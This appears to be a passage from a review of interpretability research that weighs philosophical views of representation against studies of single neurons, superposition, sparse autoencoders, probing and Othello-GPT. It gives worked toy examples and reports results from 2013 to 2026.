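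### Doing without representation altogether

Hutto and Myin go further in *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*. They argue that deflationism removes the main reason for positing mental representations, and conclude that if deflationists are right, some forms of cognition have no content.

A common example is the Watt governor, a device that controls the speed of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning arms rises and partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine down. Philosophers disagree about whether the angle of the arms represents the speed, but engineers can explain how the device works without saying that it does. Neuroscientists have a similar debate about the motor cortex, a brain area that controls movement. One approach models its neurons as tuned to variables in the body and the environment. The other treats the area as a dynamical system,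 whose current state largely determines its next one, and explains movement commands by how that state changes over time.

In one sense, the stronger claim is true of an artificial network, because the weights and the input determine the output, leaving nothing for content to determine. But a full list of the arithmetic in a large language model would contain billions of steps for each token, and nobody could read it to find out how the model handles French in general. Running the model shows only how it handles one text at a time, while a description that mentions French can cover many texts, including new ones.

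Deflationists can therefore agree that the mechanism is complete and still have good reason to talk about representations. Such talk may be worthwhile for some systems and not for others. Richmond, for example, treats the debate about the motor cortex as a question of which models are more accurate and generalize better.

### What scientists mean by the word

Deflationism would be less appealing if scientists had a precise shared concept of representation. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested whether scientists share such a concept with a survey that 736 participants completed. They analysed the answers of neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, a large majority of whom said that cognition involves representations.

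Participants read short descriptions of experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures, mostly of faces. They then rated how far they agreed with six ways of describing the response, using a seven-point scale. On average, neuroscientists and psychologists neither agreed nor disagreed that the brain activity "represented" the pictures. They were more willing to say that it responded to the pictures, processed them or carried information about them.

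Favela and Machery also varied the experiments to see what would affect the answers.

| What the experiment described | Effect on the use of "represents" |
|---|---|
| A single neuron or a whole brain area | Very little difference |
| A response to faces only, or to faces and houses | Psychologists agreed more when the response was only to faces; the effect for neuroscientists was not significant |
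| An area shown alone or as part of a larger network | No detectable effect |
| A face area that once responded to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say it misrepresented the house |

The last two results are a problem for the use view, which makes a state's role in the wider system and the possibility of error central to representation. They don't refute it, because a good theory of representation may be stricter than scientists' ordinary use of the word.

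The survey answers also clustered around the middle of the scale instead of splitting into agreement and disagreement, and they differed little between disciplines. This suggests that individual scientists are unsure how to apply the word "representation", at least to short descriptions of brain activity. In a commentary on the survey, Richmond (2023) replied that a concept can have a legitimate role in science even if it doesn't neatly sort brain activity into representations and everything else.

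Baker and colleagues found more variety in an informal poll at the 2024 Cognitive Computational Neuroscience (CCN) conference. They explained their three levels to visitors at their poster, and each visitor placed a sticker on a grid to show the level at which they thought about representations and the level at which they published. The answers covered a range of levels, but nobody reported publishing at a higher level than the one at which they thought. Some, for example, thought about how a system uses its states but published only on whether the information was usable.

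The poll reached only people who stopped at one poster, so it can't show how common each view is. It does suggest that readers could be misled when two papers both say that a layer "represents" something, because the papers may use the word differently.

### The realist reply

Realists ask why some descriptions work so much better than others. Suppose that describing a unit as representing French correctly predicts its activation on new texts, and also correctly predicts that copying a high activation into the model's run on an English prompt will make French words more likely. Describing the same unit as representing share prices would give wrong predictions in both cases. Orlandi argues that some attributions of content are better than others because of how the mechanism works, the system it belongs to and its environment. Although we can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, they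 may still represent something.

Deflationists accept only some glosses. Egan, for example, says we could interpret a system's states as representing the Dow Jones index only if they tracked the market. The predictions about the French unit come from the facts that its activation rises on French text and that raising that activation makes French words more likely. Someone who knew both facts could make the same predictions without using the word "represents".

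This is a good answer to the charge that glosses are arbitrary. If a realist replies that representation simply consists in facts like these, the two sides agree on every prediction and disagree mainly about whether to call those facts "representation".

Mace and Roskies argue in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that neuroscientists can't identify vehicles first and add content later. Neuroscientists look for signals that correlate with something of interest, then revise their ideas about the signal and its content together. They may start with one cell's firing rate and end up with a pattern across many cells. Mace and Roskies therefore doubt that Egan can keep vehicles inside the theory and content outside it.

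The problem is smaller for hidden units, because anyone with the network's code can list them without interpreting them. It is greater for directions in activation space. There are infinitely many directions, and researchers often choose one because it predicts a property such as being in French.

Egan partly answered a similar objection from a reader of her summary. She wrote that researchers do start from an ability they describe in terms of content, but that their finished explanation need not mention content. This seems right for directions too. Once researchers have found a direction, they can write it down as a list of weights and test its effects without mentioning French. But their interests influenced which direction they tested, so deflationists should probably accept that interests affect the choice of vehicles as well as content.

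### Disputes that would remain

If everyone accepted deflationism, nobody would need to ask whether a hidden unit that carries readable but unused information "really" represents it. Baker and colleagues argue that this sort of question matters less once we accept several legitimate notions of representation. But they think a related question remains: whether a system really has the structure that a theory attributes to it. Researchers could still be wrong about whether a unit responds to French in general or only to a few common words, and about whether later layers use its activation.

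Many apparent disputes about content are of this kind. For example, neuroscientists disagree about whether the fusiform face area represents faces or a broader category. Richmond interprets this as a disagreement about which abilities the area supports. If the area also helps people recognize other kinds of object, a model based only on faces will make wrong predictions.

A dispute about human thought would also remain. Egan holds that content depends on our purposes even when we attribute it to a person's thoughts, and someone could accept her account of hidden units but reject it for people. In the podcast, the neuroscientist John Krakauer insists that mental representations are real, since diseases such as Alzheimer's can take them away, and that correlations between neurons and stimuli don't explain them.

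## Whether the single unit or a pattern across units carries the meaning

To find out whether a language model represents French, a researcher can examine the activation of one hidden unit or a weighted combination of many units, which is a direction in activation space. Early studies found single units with surprisingly clear meanings. Later studies found so many confusing units that much of the field stopped interpreting units directly and instead trained second networks to find better directions. In the autumn of 2026, several groups argued that most single units are interpretable.

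### Early evidence for single units

Neuroscientists had a similar argument about brain cells. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from electrodes implanted in epilepsy patients for medical reasons. One cell responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to those of other people. Another responded to pictures of Halle Berry and also to her written name. Researchers now call these concept cells. Each patient saw only about a hundred pictures, so nobody could tell what else the cells might respond to.

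In 2017, David Bau and colleagues made the search for such units systematic with network dissection. They used images in which people had outlined and labelled objects, parts and textures. For each unit in an image network, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%, then measured how much the marked area overlapped with each labelled area. If the overlap with "lamp" was high enough, they counted the unit as a lamp detector. When they rotated the layer's axes at random, which keeps all the information but mixes the units together, they found far fewer detectors. In later work on a network that generates pictures, removing one unit associated with trees cut the number of trees by 53.3%.

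CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. In 2021, researchers found a unit in it that responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man. They called such units multimodal neurons and compared them to the Halle Berry cell.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that activated a unit most strongly and found that they usually had something visible in common. They then picked random directions in activation space, collected the images that lay furthest along each one, and found that those images had something in common too. They concluded that single units were no more meaningful than random combinations of units.

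Szegedy's result seems to conflict with Bau's rotation experiment, but the two groups measured different things. Szegedy's group judged by eye whether a set of images looked coherent, while Bau's group counted matches with a fixed list of labels. People are good at finding a theme in a handful of pictures, so a theme among the images that most activate a unit is weak evidence that the unit is the right thing to study, unless random directions do worse on the same test.

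*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image network, with principal components, the directions of greatest variation that Elman had used. Explanations based on neurons captured less of what the network did and were harder to understand. Researchers at Meta (2020) studied class selectivity, a unit's preference for one type of image, such as cats, and reported that easy-to-interpret neurons may even hinder learning.

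The larger problem was polysemantic units, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. A well-known example in InceptionV1, a 2014 image network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If most units are like this, a researcher can infer very little from a single unit's high activation.

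### Three features in two units

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a layer encodes more features than it has units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how this can work in very small networks. Each network receives a list of features x, squeezes it into a shorter list h, and tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

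Each column of W is the direction that encodes one feature. These columns are the rows of Wᵀ, so the readout for a feature measures how far h points in that feature's direction.

Suppose there are three features and only two units. The three directions can't all be at right angles, but they can be 120° apart:

- Feature 1: (1, 0)
- Feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

With the bias set to 0, some typical inputs give these results:

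| Features present | Activations of the two units | Readout before ReLU | Readout after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 only | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, because ReLU removes the two negative readouts. When two are active, they interfere, and the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel completely.

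Whether this is a good arrangement depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each one is present with probability p, independently of the others. The squared error is 0.5 when two are present and 3 when all three are, so the average error is:

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give two features a unit each and always guess the average for the third, which has an error of p(1 − p). The two errors are equal when p is 1/3. For rarer features, the 120° arrangement has the smaller error. If each feature is present 5% of the time, its error is 0.004, compared with 0.048 for the alternative.

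When features were nearly always present, the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained kept the most important ones and ignored the rest. As features became rarer, the networks stored extra ones along overlapping directions. For example, the directions of five features stored in two units formed a pentagon. Without ReLU, the networks stored no extra features, because a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. In the simplest case of overlap, two features share one unit, with a positive activation representing one and a negative activation representing the other.

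In the 120° network, the first unit's activation changes when any feature is present, so the unit looks polysemantic. But a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both units respond to both features, yet the directions are at right angles and don't interfere. A polysemantic unit may therefore mean only that the features don't line up with the units, not that the layer represents more features than it has units.

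The two units in this example also have no nonlinearity of their own, so they are more like entries of the residual stream than MLP neurons. In another experiment, the toy networks computed absolute values while their features were in superposition, so superposition isn't limited to storage. Still, the inputs were artificial and the researchers chose the features themselves. They wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

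### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along overlapping directions, a researcher has to find the directions before reading them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do this. It takes an activation vector h, computes a long list f of feature activations, and uses the list to rebuild the vector:

f = ReLU(Eh + e)

ĥ = Df + d

The columns of D are the dictionary of directions, usually many times more numerous than the units. Training adjusts E, e, D and d to minimize:

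‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the vector. The second, called an L1 penalty, grows with each feature's activation, so training pushes the autoencoder to use fewer features. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction in D, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the directions.

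The three-feature example shows why this can work and one way it can fail. When only feature 1 is present, the accurate description with the smallest penalty uses the direction (1, 0) alone. When features 1 and 2 are both present, h is (0.5, 0.87), and rebuilding it from the true directions incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary had an extra direction along (0.5, 0.87), the penalty would be only λ. If the pair is common enough, training may add a direction for "French legal text" even though the network encodes "French" and "legal" separately. The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are, so with λ at 0.2, a true activation of 1 comes out as 0.9.

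In a comment published with the work of Elhage and colleagues, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported that a sparse autoencoder had recovered the features of an artificial dataset almost exactly. Their first attempt on a real language model was inconclusive, but larger efforts at Anthropic were more successful. In 2023, Anthropic researchers found directions in a small language model for features such as Arabic script and DNA sequences, which no single unit isolated. In 2024, they extracted millions of directions from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed its activation at a very high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

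But the rebuilt activations leave out a lot. Bushnaq (2024) reports in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when the rebuilt vectors replace the originals in a language model's residual stream, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A single autoencoder at one layer does this much damage, and studying a circuit requires several. Most papers had made the damage look small by reporting the increase in loss, the model's error in predicting the next token, on a linear scale. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing the loss takes far more computing power when it is already low.

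Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied to Bushnaq that researchers didn't know how to evaluate the quality of sparse autoencoders, but that they might still be useful. In March 2025, Nanda's own team reported that, in a practical test, simple linear probes detected harmful intent in prompts better than sparse autoencoders did. The team moved much of its effort to other work. Sparse autoencoders also find plausible-looking features in networks with random weights, so a feature's plausibility is poor evidence that the network has it.

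### The return to neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, was one of the first large challenges to the new approach. It found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders for explaining a particular behaviour. Researchers had assumed that an explanation would need far more neurons than learned features. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

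The wider argument began in October 2026 with Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presents as a working hypothesis. Cammarata, now at the startup Goodfire, had worked on both the InceptionV1 studies and the multimodal neurons, and had come to believe that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. The essay argues that this belief came from misreading the evidence.

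Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata blames this on problems with the architecture, made worse by weak tools for looking at neurons, and retrained the model with later improvements that help deep layers learn. The model's size and training data stayed the same, but 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were now easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger versions divided among several neurons. This counts against the idea that networks combine unrelated features when they run short of capacity, which predicts that the smallest versions would be the hardest to interpret.

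The essay also revisits the example that introduced superposition to many researchers. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car there for later layers to read. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure for such storage. A supporter of the use view would regard the fact that nothing reads the combination as decisive, even if a probe could still recover the car from the dog neurons.

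Cammarata has similarly reinterpreted the car-and-cat neuron, and now thinks it responds to a V shape shared by the front of a car and the face of a cat. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, summarizes MIT Technology Review's October report on this. The explanation is easy to test in principle. Bare V shapes should activate the neuron, and cats and cars photographed from angles that hide the V should not. Without such a prediction, the explanation is less impressive than it sounds, since almost any two objects have some shape in common.

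For language models, Cammarata gives rough estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He counts by pole, which is one sign of a gated neuron's activation.

| Share of neuron poles | What Cammarata's group found |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

Earlier estimates were much lower. According to Cammarata, an automated study at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In Anthropic's study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it.

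Whether a neuron appears to have one job depends partly on the tools used to study it and partly on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes recursive generalization, in which a neuron's range grows during training the way a branch sprouts smaller branches. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations looked unrelated until the researchers noticed that the word "boat" came next. Their tool had missed this because it covered only the preceding text.

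Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, and on whether two similar idioms in different languages count as one thing. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles, also raises the figure. A neuron that detects French with positive activations and baseball with negative ones would score as two clean poles. Two features share one unit in this same way in the simplest of the toy networks, so a high score for poles can't by itself rule out superposition.

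### Removing the weak activations

Tigges and colleagues followed in November with more systematic tests, mostly on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models split each MLP layer into many small ones called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has one expert that is always on.

Weak activations are usually the hardest to describe, so the researchers tested how much they matter. At every layer and token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of its range.

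Bushnaq's warning about linear scales applies here too, since even a 2.9% rise could undo a good deal of training in a strong model. The 2.9% is also an average over text, so a few abilities might suffer much more than the rest.

A sparse neuron could still respond to unrelated things, so the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped the results into modes, or distinct computational roles. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the effect. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. But the researchers acknowledge that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic".

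Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Prediction.** A second model read the description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The researchers removed a neuron's activations, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations guessed from the description alone. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
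- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write new text, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the most demanding of these, because the guessed numbers have to work in place of the neuron's actual activations inside the model. Prediction against random text is much easier. A vague description such as "places in the American West" would distinguish a passage about Colorado from most random passages, but not from one about Utah.

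### What a neuron writes

Later in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They asked what a neuron contributes to the model's output, whereas most earlier work had focused on what makes a neuron fire.

What activates a neuron and how it affects the output can suggest different accounts of what it represents. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two apparently unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the token "John", since the tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. An existing automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

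To read a neuron's output vector, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from July 2026, introduced it as a way to find out which words an activation would tend to make a model say. The method starts with a small change to the residual stream at one layer and measures how much this changes the stream at the last layer, for the same token and every later one. It then averages the result over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

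J = average of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here h_t is the stream at the chosen layer for token t, and h_final,t′ is the stream at the last layer for token t′. The result is one table of numbers per layer, which researchers can apply to any vector h:

scores = softmax(W_U × norm(Jh))

W_U is the table the model uses to turn its final stream into token scores, and norm is a rescaling step. In effect, the lens replaces the remaining layers with a single average step. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a readable label for the vector.

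With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

The 1% figure is evidence against arbitrary packing. In the 120° network, changing the first unit affects the readouts of all three features. If language models packed features in this way, unrelated concepts should have turned up together much more often.

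However, the result depends on what the lens can show. Each label is a single token, but many concepts take several. A neuron that contributed to two men called John would get one label, "John", and appear to have one meaning. The readouts are also noisy in roughly the first third of a model's layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that gradients at some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, and built an improved lens that sorts activations into clusters and mostly discards the ones with poor readouts.

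Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons by what activates them and what they output, without training anything new. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding their output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

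### Is a unit describable?

Much of the argument since October has conflated three claims: that single neurons have accurate short descriptions, that these descriptions are enough to explain what a model does, and that combinations of neurons add little. Each could be true while another is false.

The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong where neurons are highly active and much weaker elsewhere. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a tiny share of its causal effect. The inputs that cause lower activations are often very different, and a description based on the top activations doesn't reliably predict them. They suggest describing each neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts. Their result seems to contradict the finding that the top and bottom 3% of activations account for most of a neuron's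 effect, but both could hold if the important range begins well below the peak. The top 3% is a much wider range than the handful of extreme examples that researchers traditionally look at, and Oikarinen and Weng tested their descriptions on image networks.

The texts matter too, and earlier studies had already found that a neuron's description can change with the dataset. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, asks which texts Goodfire used, since people most need explanations when a model meets something unusual. It proposes harder cases:

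- patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words strung together
- rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasize in training
- attempts to get around a model's safeguards

A decisive test would fix the descriptions in advance and then use them to predict activations on these texts, including weak activations and near misses such as Utah for Colorado. Random directions and sparse-autoencoder features should go through the same procedure. Tigges and colleagues built random-direction baselines, which is the right response to Szegedy's finding. If neurons also score clearly higher than random directions on difficult text, they are describable in a sense that random directions are not. If the scores are close, a clever describer can probably find a plausible description for any direction.

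Chris Potts of Stanford University is unconvinced by the essay so far. According to *Media Monitor*, Potts told MIT Technology Review that it is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. His criticism applies more strongly to the 90% estimate, which comes from informal audits, than to the prediction and simulation tests published three weeks later.

### Are the described units enough?

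inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended Goodfire's sparsity test from one model to 23. They ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and 17 of them were dense models, which have no experts. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss each time and measured how many neurons a model had to keep for each token.

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. The number also rose in the other three dense model families.

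| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At ten words per neuron, describing the neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for a single token would take nearly three million words, which makes it hard to read the model neuron by neuron. A narrow question can involve far fewer neurons. inneratom-ai credits Transluce with showing that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful, and the circuit for verb agreement needed only about 100 neurons.

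The study also redid the count for the model Goodfire had tested, this time including the always-on expert, which Goodfire had left untouched and uncounted. Under Goodfire's rule, the model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer lowers the share to 12% for the same loss. The model is still sparser than the dense ones, but by less than Goodfire's figure suggested.

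Neurons in experts may also look more selective than they are. A neuron receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert, so if those tokens are similar, the ones that activate the neuron most strongly will be similar too. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. This may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, but nobody has tested this yet.

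Keeping only a small share of the real activations shows that the rest are mostly dispensable, but not that the descriptions capture the ones that remain. To test that, researchers would have to replace the activations of all the important neurons at once with values guessed from their descriptions and measure the loss. The 73% in the simulation test concerns the damage from removing a given neuron, so it doesn't show whether small errors in hundreds of thousands of neurons would cancel out or add up. Expressing the result in lost computing power, as Bushnaq did for sparse autoencoders, would allow a fair comparison between the two methods.

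Some of the harshest criticism is about this gap. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's figure can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%, because someone could label nine neurons in ten reasonably well and still be unable to explain how the model writes a working program.

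### Do combinations matter?

The exclusive-or network shows that accurate descriptions of single units can leave open whether the meaning lies in those units or in a pattern across them. Its two hidden units are accurately described as "number of 1s" and "both inputs are 1", but the answer comes from the combination h₁ − 2h₂, which neither description mentions. A reader can work out the combination from the weights when there are two units, but may need a name for it when there are 286,000.

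Language models use combinations of units at some points. The entries of the residual stream have no special meaning on their own, so anything a model stores there has to be a direction. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers replaced the J-lens direction for "France" with the one for "China", Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. Individual neurons could still be readable, because many neurons could each add a little to the same direction, and many later ones could read it.

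Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. They conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but still readable.

A researcher could test whether combinations of neurons carry more than their individual descriptions do by swapping in activations from other texts. Suppose several neurons are active on a French legal text, some described as responding to French and others to law. The researcher would replace each neuron's activation with one recorded on a different text that fits that neuron's description, using a separate text for each neuron. If the model's output hardly changes, the descriptions contain nearly everything that matters for the output. If the output changes substantially even though replacing any one activation alone has little effect, the model depends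 on relations between the exact values, and researchers will still need directions to describe those relations.

According to *Media Monitor*, Nanda told MIT Technology Review that the work is interesting but does not significantly change the overall picture of the field. Cammarata accepts that it is not a full solution and that it is still unknown how much combinations of neurons matter.

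## Whether information found in activations is information the network uses

A description of the information in a unit or direction can be accurate even if no later layer uses that information. The usable-format view and the use view differ on such cases. The two-unit toy network, whose second unit had no effect on the output, was built to show this difference, but trained networks also contain readable information that they don't need.

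### Properties that couldn't help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on an equally large sample in which tense did vary. They repeated the experiment with the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

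They then trained probes to predict each property from the networks' activations. These are the results for a network that averages its hidden states over all the words of a sentence:

| Property | Probe accuracy when the property varied in training | Probe accuracy when it never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

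Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes couldn't have succeeded by memorizing words, because the words that reveal each property differed between their training and test sentences.

Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

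The researchers used an artificial task to remove any influence from real language. The network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units retained less information about it.

These experiments show that a network can encode a property it didn't need for its training task. They don't quite show that the trained network doesn't use the property, because the researchers never changed the activations. Tense could still affect the network's output in some accidental way when the input is a present-tense sentence.

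### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did change the activations. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and removed one grammatical property at a time:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activation vector h.
2. Remove the direction w that the probe relies on. If w has length 1, the new vector is h′ = h − (w · h)w.
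3. Train another probe on the new vectors and remove its direction too. Continue until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the result to BERT's final word-prediction layer and see how many words it still gets right.

When a property has many possible values, each round removes several directions from the vector. Removing any large part of a vector could hurt the model's predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy before any removal was high, about 94%, because the word it had to predict was visible in the input.

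| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
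| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the starts and ends of phrases fairly well, but removing that information did not lower the network's accuracy. Removing the broad part of speech, such as noun or verb, lowered accuracy by about 32 percentage points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. This is good evidence that the final layer depends on the part-of-speech directions.

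The researchers concluded that BERT uses grammatical relations, such as subject or object, but their comparison can't support that conclusion. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and erasing grammatical relations meant removing 738 of them, which destroys nearly everything. Removing random dimensions was almost as damaging. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, the two kinds of removal gave exactly the same accuracy.

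"Amnesic Probing" also checked whether it had removed only the intended property. It gave the model the correct labels as extra input, retrained the model's last step, and measured whether accuracy recovered. Accuracy returned to 97% for the broad part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

The finding on phrases is also limited because the removal happened just before the output, and BERT might have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. With the words hidden, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%, which suggests that BERT used this information slightly. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. The experiment therefore shows that BERT barely needs linearly encoded phrase boundaries at its last layer to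 predict words.

### A board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known positive case is Othello-GPT. Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board. A player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the legal moves depend on the whole position.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict the next move in a game from a list of earlier moves. It was given only the names of the squares, without the board or the rules. They trained one version on random legal games and another on championship games. The version trained on random games almost always predicted legal moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the question this raised of whether the model had learned superficial statistics of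 move lists or kept track of the board.

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, but probes with a hidden layer were wrong on less than 2% of squares. The researchers then used these nonlinear probes to edit the activations. They adjusted the activation vector step by step until the probe's output showed a changed disc on one square, then let the model continue from there. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the model's predictions contained an average of 2.7 errors without the edit and about 0.1 with it.

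Some of the altered boards could never occur in a real game, so the model couldn't have learned their legal moves from similar games. Its correct predictions suggest that it works out legal moves from something like a board.

The poor results of the linear probes turned out to have a simple explanation. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. A linear probe can read these labels accurately. To get from them to colours, a decoder has to combine two facts:

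colour = owner × player

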